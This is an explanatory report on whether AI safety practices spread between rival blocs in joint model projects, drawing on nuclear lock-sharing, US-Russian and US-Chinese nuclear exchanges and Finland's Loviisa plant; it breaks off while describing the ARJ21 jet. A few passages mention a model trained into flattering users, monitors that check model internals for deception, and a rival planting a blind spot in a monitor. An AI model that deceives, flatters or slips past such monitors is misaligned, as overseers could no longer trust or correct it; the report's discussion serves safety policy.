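# How AI safety practices travel when rival blocs build models together

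## What joint model projects are, and what it means for a safety norm to travel

In a joint model project, organisations from two or more countries contribute people, money, computing power, data or model weights to one AI model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. The partners usually bring different safety practices, the steps a developer takes to prevent harm, such as testing a model before release. Some practices rest on a safety norm, a shared expectation that developers ought to follow the practice even when nobody enforces it. An organisation's safety culture underlies both its practices and its norms. It consists of the habits and priorities that shape how staff treat risk when safety takes time or money.

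When such partners work together, the stricter one's safety practices may spread to the other or weaken. The partners may also agree on a common standard, or each may keep its own practices. Which of these happens matters most when the partners belong to rival blocs. A bloc is a group of countries that share an alliance, export rules or technology supply, such as the US and its allies or China and its partners.

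It is also hardest to find there, because the partners with the most different safety cultures build together least often. No US and Chinese organisations are publicly known to have jointly built a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each restrict access to their products in China, and US-led rules keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers.

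Researchers in the US and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to a Georgetown University count cited in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). But both countries publish so much that they would share many papers even if they had no particular interest in each other. To correct for size, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. It compares the number that each pair of countries wrote together with the number a randomised network would produce, given each country's total collaborations and number of partners. For 2017 to 2021, the US had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they did not have such a tie with each other. Since 2000, the tie between them has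 fallen further and further below the expected level, although the number of joint papers rose.

Politics may not be the whole reason. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) finds that the share of China's papers with international co-authors fell across all 20 subject areas it covers, including psychology. It attributes much of the fall to the growth of research capacity inside China, which gives scientists there less need of foreign colleagues. But that would weaken China's foreign ties in general, and Gallo and colleagues found the American tie weak relative to China's other foreign ties.

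The existing projects are therefore a skewed sample. Most join partners whose standards were already similar, so a partner changes little when it adopts the other's practice, and the adoption is hard to notice. Evidence about partners with very different standards has to come from partial cases in AI and from other technologies that rivals have built together.

### Forms of joint work

Much international cooperation on AI does not involve building anything. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), a paper mainly about the risks of such cooperation, distinguishes coordination from collaboration. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. The paper's example is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU affirmed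 shared intentions for AI. Parties collaborate when they pursue common goals jointly. For this, the paper cites a joint testing exercise by the US and UK AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) is a newer case of coordination. Six governments, ten companies and several civil society groups signed it on 9 November, promising a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a standard format for publishing results that are not sensitive. The first signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not the US government, the Chinese government or any Chinese company. If the signatories run tests together, that part of the work becomes collaboration. The distinction matters for evidence because two countries that adopt the same test after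 signing a declaration may each have had their own reasons, whereas engineers on a joint project can watch how the other side behaves when a test result is inconvenient.

Collaborations range from loose to tight. In a co-authored paper, the loosest kind, researchers exchange ideas and perhaps code, but their employers' release rules don't change.

Building on another bloc's open weights is a somewhat tighter form of collaboration, at least technically. One developer publishes a trained model (the base model) and another trains it further into a derived model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 and allowed developers everywhere to run and adapt it, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The article also cites figures from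 Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, that give Chinese models 41 per cent of the past year's downloads. How much technology passes between two organisations is separate from how close they are. A programmer can download a complete Chinese model without ever meeting anyone who made it, and two co-authors may speak every week without exchanging a model.

A licensed or financed partnership adds a contract and a continuing relationship. The German retail conglomerate Schwarz Group committed €500 million in financing to a venture between two AI developers, Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany, according to the companies' announcement, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (Schwarz Digits, 2026). In a smaller example, *Chinese AI firms expand South-South local language model cooperation* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, reports that a Chinese company supports the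 "digital human" that demonstrates services to visitors at Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms operator. A financier or supplier can make money or technology conditional on a safety practice and can ask for proof. Open-weight licences can also carry conditions, but the publisher has few ways to detect a breach.

A merger puts both staffs under one management. Cohere and Aleph Alpha agreed terms for one in September 2026, subject to regulators' approval (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). The combined company would have more than 1,000 employees and headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. The firms call it a merger, but a source familiar with the deal told Riehl's outlet, BetaKit, that Cohere, the larger firm, is buying Aleph Alpha. The distinction matters for safety practice because a buyer's procedures tend to prevail by default. However, the new company's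 chief research officer is to be Samuel Weinbach, a co-founder of Aleph Alpha, so Aleph Alpha could instead influence Cohere's procedures in the part of the firm that trains models.

The tightest arrangement would be a single multinational laboratory that several countries own, staff and govern together. Nobody has yet built a frontier model this way. Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project as cases of rivals pooling money and expertise on something too expensive for one of them alone. In AI, the best-known laboratory to span the US-Chinese divide is Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. A team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a major advance in deep learning, in 2015. But one American company owns the laboratory, so it has one set of corporate rules and no second partner to bargain with.

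### Where the safety decisions fall

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, points out that models are made in stages, sometimes by different developers. How the developers divide the stages largely determines who makes each safety decision.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Safety decisions at this stage are about the data. Developers can filter out harmful content or dangerous knowledge before the model learns from it. A partner who joins later and dislikes the filtering cannot redo it cheaply.

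Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses. Developers train it on chosen examples, or reward the answers that people prefer and penalise the others. This takes a great deal of human labour but much less computing power than pretraining, so a partner without a giant data centre can do it. The lower computing requirement also makes it the easiest stage for a second developer to change the first one's decisions.

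Safety evaluation is the structured testing of what a model can do or how it behaves. In practice it overlaps with post-training, since developers alternate between adjusting the model and testing it until the results satisfy them. Somebody has to choose which dangers to test for, who runs the tests and what result would stop the release. Even a thorough evaluation leaves doubt, because pre-release tests do not reliably predict what happens in use.

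At release, the developer chooses how others get the model. If it keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers, it can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

Developers increasingly spread their safeguards over training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. In a joint project, different partners may control different layers. One partner might carefully filter the pretraining data and strictly limit who may use its models, while the other does the post-training and publishes the weights. The finished model would still reflect the filtering, but the first partner's access rules would no longer work because anyone could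 download the weights.

### How safety cultures differ

Reputation is a poor guide to which partner is stricter. Developers' obligations and public promises are easier to compare, and those in the US, China and the EU differ in kind as much as in how strict they are.

American companies largely write their own rules. They do this mainly through frontier safety frameworks, documents that describe how a company will manage risks as its models grow more capable. This typically means testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and adding safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Twelve companies worldwide published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes risk management as still largely voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since been working on an industry body modelled on the one that oversees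 US brokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). California made some of this mandatory in 2025 with an act that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

In China the state sets the rules, and it began with content and registration. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, providers are responsible for what their systems generate. A company whose public service could sway opinion must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, judges China more aggressive than the US in adopting AI laws and requirements for public chatbots. But the 2023 measures do not apply to developers who offer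 no service to the public in China, so they leave out much of what happens to a model once foreigners download it. There are signs that industry leaders are interested in the more extreme risks, but these come from public remarks, which are weaker evidence than published procedures. Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the AI developer DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of its rival Z.ai, have both spoken about safety evaluation and responsible deployment, according to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing.

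The EU attaches binding duties to general-purpose models themselves. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers that place such a model on the European market to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, providers must also run evaluations that include deliberate attacks on the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply regardless of the developer's nationality, so an American or Chinese partner takes them on by selling in Europe.

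The stricter partner can differ from one practice to the next, so a claim that a safety norm has travelled needs to specify which norm. Within one project, the Chinese side might be stricter about checking a chatbot's political content before launch, while the American side might be stricter about testing whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

### Telling whether a norm has travelled

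If the rigour of one practice, testing before release, were scored on a ten-point scale, one partner might start at 8 and the other at 4. No such scale exists, but the numbers help distinguish four outcomes.

| Outcome | Stricter partner ends at | Less strict partner ends at | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 8 | 7 | The less strict partner took up most of the other's practice |
| Dilution | 5 | 4 | The stricter partner relaxed its practice |
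| Harmonisation | 6 | 6 | Both moved to one common standard |
| Separation | 8 | 4 | Each kept its own standard for its own part of the work |

Harmonisation is harder to interpret because a common standard can be set at any level. If the stricter partner starts at 8 and the less strict partner at 4, a common standard of 8 would be complete spread and one of 4 would be complete dilution. At 6, the less strict partner has gained two points and the stricter partner has lost two, so the average is unchanged. An announcement that partners have aligned their standards therefore doesn't show whether their models are safer.

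Separation is risky too, because both partners work on the shared model and a flaw that the less rigorous one misses can reach the public. The joint product may then deserve a score nearer 4 than 8. This also counts as dilution, since the product meets a lower standard than the stricter partner would have required alone, even though neither partner has changed its practices. The partners and the product are therefore worth scoring separately.

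Some of the change might have happened without the project. Suppose the less strict partner's score rises from 4 to 7 during the project, while the scores of comparable developers outside it rise from 4 to 6 over the same years because of a new law or a frightening accident. Then perhaps only one point of the three-point rise is due to the project.

A partner can also raise its score for show. Better evidence of real transmission is that the partner has written the practice down, follows it even when that means giving something up, and keeps it after the project ends. A written practice gives new staff something to learn from and outsiders something to check, though many organisations have good manuals that nobody reads. Postponing a launch because of a bad test result, when a competitor is about to release, is stronger evidence than a written practice or careful testing in a quiet month.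 If a contract obliges a company to spend six weeks attacking the joint model in search of flaws, the test of whether the practice lasts is how long the company spends on the next model it builds alone. If it spends only one week, the contract secured compliance while it ran, but the company did not adopt the norm.

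## People working together: how safety know-how passes between engineers

Engineers can email a written safety procedure to colleagues abroad, but an email often can't convey the skill needed to apply it. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, know-how that people pick up by working with someone and can't fully write down.

In 1981 Fang Yi, a Chinese vice premier, asked the American physicist Louis Rosen how China could catch up with Western science. Rosen ran a particle accelerator at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He advised Fang to send hundreds of the brightest young scientists abroad every year, each for at least a year, because short visits wouldn't show them the social and political conditions that science needs. Fang then asked whether Rosen would take some of them, and Los Alamos did. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and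 took part in many of the later exchanges, recounts the conversation in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

Engineers can pass on some safety techniques with much less contact than this. They can build a fence from a drawing, for instance. The clearest evidence about what rivals can share with each other comes from the locks on nuclear weapons.

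### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The US State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes such locks as supplements to the administrative controls on using the weapons. Around 1960 those controls could be weak. At a German airfield, American inspectors found a foreign pilot in the cockpit of a plane loaded with nuclear weapons, guarded by one 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the plane started to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the inspection, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

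The first locks were mechanical, with a three-digit combination. Later ones had four digits, so that two people could each hold half the code. A competent engineer who hears the idea can build something similar, but a thief with time and tools might wire around it. Designers therefore moved the lock deep inside the weapon and tied it to the firing system. In later versions, entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. Adding a lock like that requires detailed knowledge of how the rest of the weapon works.

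A perfect copy of the device would still be only part of the practice. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) attributes control over weapons to a combination of design features, operating procedures, security and safety rules. Somebody has to decide who holds the codes and how crews receive them. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, said that for years the unlock code at US missile silos was eight zeros, which the Air Force denies. If Blair was right, the crews had the lock but lacked the safety culture it depended on.

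### Ding's theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, used these locks to study when a nuclear power will help a rival make its weapons safer. His *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) starts from the premise that each side gains something when the other has good locks. If a rival's weapon goes off by accident or in the wrong hands, it may hit the other side or make that side think a war has begun.

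Ding argues that whether the help arrives depends on how complex the technique is. An official can explain a simple lock in a conversation. The rival's engineers then build their own version, and neither side has to see the other's weapons.

A complex weapon lock is hard to share for two reasons. Its designers have tacit knowledge, which they can pass on only by working through problems with the recipient's engineers. And because the lock is tied into the whole weapon, engineers can't usefully discuss it for long without discussing how the weapon works. The recipient may have to reveal where its weapons are vulnerable, and the helper may reveal how someone could defeat its own locks. Both will hold back unless they trust each other not to exploit what they learn. That trust comes largely from earlier contact between their scientists.

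Ding tested the theory on four cases, using archives and 20 interviews.

| Possible recipient | Years | Technique | What the US did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic locks | Shared them |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex locks | Withheld them |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Withheld them, but gave a $100 million package of simpler aid |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security techniques | Shared them |

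The nuclear cases fit this pattern. The US shared the basic technique with its main enemy, but shared complex ones only with Russia, whose weapons scientists had come to know their American counterparts. Hostility can't explain why the US withheld its advanced locks from Pakistan, because American officials were willing at the time to pay for Pakistan's nuclear security.

Recipients had their own reason for caution. A lock from a foreign laboratory might contain a hidden backdoor, such as a way to disable the weapons from outside during a war, and Pakistani officials worried about this. One partial solution is "negative guidance", in which the recipient's engineers describe what they plan to build and the helper tells them only what won't work. If they are considering three designs and the helper warns them off the second, they may save a year of failed work, while the helper keeps its own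 design secret. They also build every part themselves, so the helper has little opportunity to plant a backdoor. But they still have to show a rival their plans, so negative guidance only reduces the need for trust.

### How the exchange with Russia worked

Russia is the only one of the four cases in which complex help went through, and the Russians had asked for it. After the Soviet collapse, they had to bring huge numbers of warheads home from the other former republics and dismantle them. In November 1991 Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, went to Washington and requested help with weapon safety and security, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University.

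US and Russian engineers began with a container meant to protect the plutonium cores of dismantled warheads in an accident. Its design revealed little about either side's weapons. In December 1992 a Russian delegation reviewed the first impact and fire tests at Sandia, the US laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. The delegation also visited Los Alamos, where, on the sidelines, it asked for a separate meeting about problems that might slow the dismantling of warheads. Participants from both countries describe these events in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in Monterey, California.

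Washington was slow to respond, so in early 1993 Sandia started a programme with its own money. That July, six Americans met about 30 Russians in Yekaterinburg. They planned workshops on risk assessment and safe transport, and decided to write a glossary so that both sides would use terms the same way. By the end of September they had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in all, and several hundred Russian specialists had dealt with the Americans. The two governments did not sign their formal agreement, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, until December 1994.

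The participants chose their subjects carefully. Rady Ilkaev of VNIIEF, one of Russia's two main weapons laboratories, recalled that the Americans were ahead in the technical means of safety. He looked for work that would be useful to Russia without touching on sensitive research. Briefing slides published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) set out similar rules for joint work in basic science. The laboratories were to keep to unclassified topics, avoid direct applications to warheads and make sure that both countries benefited. Lev Ryabev, a former senior official in Russia's atomic energy ministry, said at the roundtable that there would be suspicion if only one side gained.

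The relationship gave the Americans a way to share a solution to a safety problem with the Russians. Both countries had bonded high explosive directly to the plutonium core of some warheads, which made the warheads dangerous to take apart. The Americans had found that a solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, dissolves the explosive. They had heard from other sources that the Russians had the same problem, so they arranged for someone to present a paper on the solvent at a joint meeting. The next morning the Russians thanked them for "a gift", according to a recollection published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023).

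Contact between engineers can matter even when the technique itself can be put into writing. The name of a solvent is easy to write down, but the Americans had to know that the Russians needed it, and the Russians had to be able to accept it without admitting a weakness. A regular technical meeting solved both problems.

The recipients also did much of the building. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes a project in which a Russian institute developed an automated system for tracking warheads in storage and transport, using only Russian technology. Engineers from Sandia and the institute then evaluated it together. The exchange agreement expired in 2005, but the project continued until 2008, when it ended just short of its final test.

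It is hard to say how much safer all this made Russia's weapons. Hecker (2023) points out in *Epilogue* that in the nearly 25 years after the Soviet collapse, Russia's nuclear complex had no serious accident and lost no weapons to theft. That record reflects all American aid as well as the Russians' own efforts, and nobody knows what would have happened without the exchange.

The channel also depended on particular people. David Nokes of Sandia and Paul White of Los Alamos, two of its American founders, write in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* that some participants have retired or died and that no new generation has got to know its counterparts. The ability to ring a Russian colleague about a fire near a nuclear site probably hasn't survived the end of the agreement, though a published manual would have.

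### What survived of the exchanges with China

Agnew later directed Los Alamos. In 1982, after leaving the lab, he became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links. He took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

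By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China relied more on careful handling than on design to keep its warheads safe. Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design standard under which an accidental detonation at any single point in the explosive produces no significant nuclear yield. His Chinese hosts were interested in working on warhead safety, and he recommended including it in a joint programme. The State Department instead limited the work to nonproliferation and safeguards, the methods for checking that nuclear material stays where it should, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. The laboratories ran workshops and, in June 1998, a week-long demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material. In the process, Hecker writes, they lost the close ties they had built with China's weapons scientists.

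The programme collapsed in 1999. A congressional inquiry that began by examining satellite launches produced the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs. An expert panel for the CIA director agreed that Chinese spies had obtained classified design information, but advised against ending scientific contacts. China cut off the US weapons laboratories anyway. A few years later, a Chinese general offered to resume the programme if the Americans stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and it never resumed.

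Civil work lasted much longer and provides the best evidence that people passed on safety practices. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories to study safeguards. They worked under Sun Zuxun, who had spent a year at Rosen's accelerator. According to Hecker, this group laid the foundation of China's safeguards system and first applied its methods at the country's two nuclear power plants. Hecker visited Sun's institute in 1994 and found safety and security practices lax or non-existent. He reports a dramatic improvement over some 40 visits since. The practices seem to have outlasted the joint project, which suggests that they really spread, although China's membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency also pushed the country to adopt them.

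In 2011 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a nuclear security centre in Beijing that would draw on some of this know-how. Pregenzer, a Sandia scientist, wrote during the design phase that its testing facilities would be based largely on Sandia's. The centre opened in 2016 and trains people from across the Asia-Pacific to test security equipment, detect intruders and stop smuggling. Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, thinks a similar high-level project would be extremely difficult today. But a Chinese agency still runs the centre, and in July 2026 it hosted an unofficial meeting of American and Chinese experts. NTI helped to organise the meeting because rivalry between the governments had derailed official talks.

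It is less certain whether any of this reached China's weapons sites. Hecker believes that the weapons complex learned from the civil institute and that security improved at all Chinese nuclear sites. But in the same account, he writes that the Americans aren't sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because they had lost direct contact with it.

Hecker also describes how his Chinese colleagues came to worry about nuclear terrorism. When he raised it in 2004, they saw it as a largely foreign problem, and he says it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. However, Hecker is describing the effect of his own persuasion. He also says that Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons academy, was already keen in January 2004 to work on terrorism risks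 at the Olympics, so at least one influential person needed little persuading.

Later workshops went further into this kind of shared judgement. From 2014 to 2020, Stanford researchers and Chinese nuclear experts analysed smuggling and "dirty bomb" scenarios, partly through tabletop exercises. Brandt and Hecker (2023) explain in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* that the participants largely avoided disputes over transferring technology by working on what a security system should defend against rather than on the hardware, which the Chinese could build themselves.

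### Testing the theory

Ding studied only four cases, and he chose them himself. The US was also the potential helper in all four, so the results may partly reflect American law and habits. Russia may have been the helper in another case. Hecker's team suspected in 1994 that Russia had already given China some help with coded locks, but too little is public to show whether it did, or whether trust came before the help.

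A more basic objection is that politics may explain the whole pattern. Governments allow exchanges with countries they get on with, and engineers often come to trust each other once they meet. Trust would then be a by-product of good political relations. Russia in the 1990s fits this explanation as well as it fits Ding's. Ilkaev himself cites the approval of both countries' leaders as one reason the work went so fast.

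Of the four cases, the Soviet one is the best evidence that sharing doesn't require good relations. The US shared basic locks with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, a period that included the building of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis.

Neither politics nor technical complexity easily explains why Washington refused to help China in 1982. The two countries had established full diplomatic relations three years earlier and both opposed the Soviet Union, so politics should have favoured the request. About half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981, so the US had a simple design it could have described. Officials cited a treaty, but it was still in force when the US shared more advanced techniques with Russia.

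The case of China in the mid-1990s comes closest to separating the effects of trust from those of politics, because the scientists got on better than their governments did. They had toured each other's laboratories, and the Chinese side wanted to discuss warhead safety, but the US government excluded the subject. Ding could answer that there wasn't yet enough trust, and Hecker did expect to need years of easier projects before the most sensitive ones. But the State Department set the limits before the scientists could find out how far they would get. This suggests that politics can block an exchange even when engineers get along, and that trust matters more once they have permission to talk.

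Engineers also have to discuss safety for safety know-how to pass between them. China's weapons academy has worked with Russian weapons institutes since the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to weapons. Hecker writes that a review of open Russian sources found little sign that the two sides discussed security, accident prevention or the control of nuclear material. Some of that work may be secret, but two laboratories can collaborate for three decades without sharing much safety practice.

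### AI practices, from easy to hard to copy

Nobody has tested Ding's theory on AI developers, but it suggests which of their safety practices should travel most easily.

A published risk framework is the easiest safety practice to copy. A developer can download a competitor's document and adopt the same danger thresholds and promised safeguards within days. But the document doesn't supply the judgement behind it, such as how worrying an ambiguous result has to be before someone stops a model's launch.

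A test suite, a set of tasks with code to score the answers, is somewhat harder to pass on. The code runs anywhere, but testers need skill to bring out a model's full abilities. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks when testers simply ask it, and 60 when they give it good tools and several attempts. An inexperienced team might report 20 and conclude that the model is safe. Working beside an experienced team for a week could correct that mistake more reliably than reading a longer manual.

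Alignment training, the part of post-training that tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, depends much more on tacit knowledge. Researchers have published the main methods, but the results also depend on which examples developers choose, what they tell the people who rate answers, and how the base model responds. Teams learn much of this from failed training runs, which companies have little reason to publicise. Negative guidance would suit this stage well. One developer could warn another that a certain way of rewarding answers had produced a model that flattered users, without handing over any data. But the same advice might make the recipient's model more useful, and so more competitive.

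Monitoring a model's internals is probably the hardest practice to pass on, and the closest to the later nuclear locks. Developers check the activity inside the network as it runs for patterns that indicate deception, for example. They usually have to fit each monitor to one model, since the same idea can take a different form inside another. A partner who helped fit it would need access to the model and would learn what the monitor misses. The recipient might fear that a rival had built a deliberate blind spot into the monitor.

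AI engineers have an advantage over weapons designers because they can practise together on an open-weight model, whose details are already public, and then apply the skill at home. The nuclear laboratories had only rough substitutes, such as the container project and the demonstration at a civil site. Practising on an open model makes tacit skills easier to teach, but a developer still has to adapt the monitor to its own secret model alone or let a partner see inside it.

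RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from permissive action links. It recommends that the US consider avoiding technical cooperation, which might advance China's AI capabilities, and focus on subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting. Protocols are easy to share, but incident reporting may be harder, because an honest report shows a rival where one's systems fail. American and Russian weapons experts did consult each other about fires and about trouble with particular warheads, but Nokes and White attribute that to trust from years of working together. RAND also argues that early contact between experts may make later cooperation possible, which seems to apply to incident reporting as much as to technical work.

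### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft's Beijing laboratory is the nearest thing in AI to what Rosen advised. Since 1998, Chinese researchers have spent years at a time there in an American company's research culture, and many have gone on to senior positions in Chinese AI. The laboratory is therefore an obvious place to check whether people carry safety practices between the two countries.

No public evidence traces a specific safety practice from the laboratory to a Chinese developer. The closest evidence is the career of Ya-Qin Zhang, who ran the laboratory and later became president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. In 2024 Zhang co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a paper in *Science* that called for stronger safety research and government oversight. The paper shows concern about AI risk but doesn't show that a safety practice passed from the laboratory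 to Baidu, and it appeared a decade after Zhang left Microsoft.

Timing may explain much of the gap. Many of the laboratory's best-known alumni left before AI companies wrote frontier safety frameworks or tested models for dangerous abilities, so they could take research skills with them but not those practices. Similarly, Hecker says the Chinese weapons scientists who returned from the West brought home less secret information than people assume, and more understanding of how American institutions work, including the habit of checking computer codes against experiments.

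A habit like that could make a developer safer, but it is hard to trace because people may not call it a safety practice. The evidence would be stronger if a former Microsoft researcher had set up a release review at a Chinese company, colleagues could say where the idea came from, and the review had delayed a launch.

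## Project rules: who decides what is safe enough

People who learn a safety practice abroad still have to persuade someone at home to use it. A partner, customer or regulator that can refuse approval can spread its standard more directly, by making it a condition of the project.

A project's rules can pass a safety practice from one side to the other in four steps. First, someone writes the requirement precisely enough to tell whether the other side has met it. Second, someone checks the work against the requirement. Third, if the work falls short, whoever holds the veto refuses to approve it, pay for it or let it into the market. Fourth, after the project ends, the other side either keeps the practice in its later work or drops it.

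Suppose a financier requires that a joint model give dangerous answers to at most 5 of 1,000 test questions, and the model gives 40. The financier can make the model safer by withholding payment until the developer reduces that number to 5. If it pays anyway, the limit is only advisory.

AI projects are too recent to provide much evidence on whether a safety practice outlasts the project that required it. There are decades of evidence from nuclear power and aviation on what suppliers do after a customer with strict requirements leaves.

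### Loviisa: a Soviet reactor built to Finnish rules

Finland's first nuclear power plant, at Loviisa on the south coast, has two Soviet-designed reactors, which started up in 1977 and 1980. The Finnish and Soviet sides negotiated the technical details between 1967 and 1970 and found that Finnish safety requirements differed in several respects from Soviet practice, according to *Operations experience in Finland*, a 1986 account by Sjoblom and Toivola, two engineers at Finnish nuclear plants.

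The largest change was the containment, a gas-tight building that holds in radioactive steam if a pipe breaks. Western plants had one, and the Finns wanted one too. It didn't fit the Soviet design easily. The reactor's six horizontal steam generators needed a very wide building, and some components would not have survived an accident inside an ordinary containment. Redesigning those components would have taken too long, so the engineers chose a containment that stores large amounts of ice, which condenses escaping steam and keeps the pressure down. They sized it for a complete break of the main cooling pipe.

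The plant also has four emergency pumps, any one of which can do the whole job, and its emergency diesel generators have the same redundancy. If a safety component fails, the operators have at most three days to repair it before they must shut the plant down.

The Finnish state could refuse permission for a nuclear plant at several points. According to Sjoblom and Toivola, a plant needed one permit for construction, another before its fuel entered the country and a third to operate. A ministry issued the permits, and a separate safety authority reviewed the plant. According to *With Attention to Detail*, a newsletter article from the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, the Finns inspected every welded joint. They even asked the welders to work more slowly, in case tired workers made mistakes, and the welders slowed down.

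However, Finland met its standard partly by relying on others instead of its Soviet partner, and a supplier doesn't learn much from a requirement that somebody else fulfils. According to *History*, by the plant's owner, Fortum, the reactor, turbine and generator came from the Soviet Union, while the safety, control and automation systems were Western. Jåfs (2009) concludes in *Introduktionen av kärnkraften i Finland*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with people who shaped the project, that Finnish engineering firms made up for gaps in Soviet competence in certain areas.

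In some ways the Soviet side was more cautious than the Finns. Soviet designers made many components larger than Western manufacturers would have, so disturbances at Loviisa develop more slowly and strain the equipment less. According to a 2001 report by STUK, Finland's nuclear safety authority, the owner raised the reactors' thermal power by 9.1 per cent in the 1990s with few changes on the reactor side, where the design margins were large.

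The stricter standard has lasted at Loviisa itself. STUK reported in 2001 that the owner had made safety improvements every year since the plant started up. It is less clear what the supplier kept. Mikhail Rogov, a Rosatom manager, said at the plant's anniversary in 2017 that later projects adopted and improved many solutions first used there. He was speaking for the company that sells those plants, and he did not list the solutions.

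The Soviet Union's other exports suggest the effect was more limited. In the 1980s it completed reactors of the same size in Hungary and Czechoslovakia with a different system for trapping steam and without a containment like Loviisa's. Its larger reactors had full containments, starting in 1980, but by then Soviet engineers had other reasons to want them, including the Western designs they could read about. Finland got a safer plant, but the supplier kept building to a lower standard for customers who accepted it. In the terms used earlier, the product scored 8, while its supplier may have stayed near 4.

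A smaller practice did continue after construction. As of 2001, STUK and its Russian counterpart exchanged information every quarter about the Finnish plants and the Russian plants at Kola and Leningrad. Finland could not refuse anything at the Russian plants, but its regulator had a regular way to hear about problems there.

### The ARJ21: a regulator that could only close its own market

The ARJ21, a regional jet with up to 90 seats, is the first Chinese-designed jet airliner to enter commercial service. COMAC, a state-owned company, makes it. China's aviation regulator, the CAAC, had to certify the jet, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) observed the certification process from 2010.

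The FAA's interest went back to a 1991 agreement under which China accepted nearly all American aviation products, while the US accepted no Chinese designs. Huang (2019), a specialist at a Chinese civil aviation institute, writes in *What does The China-US IPA Bring to China* that Washington promised to accept Chinese designs once it found that China's certification system produced results equivalent to its own. By 2017 it had done so only for small and commuter aircraft and a handful of equipment types. The ARJ21 gave the CAAC a chance to show that it could certify an airliner.

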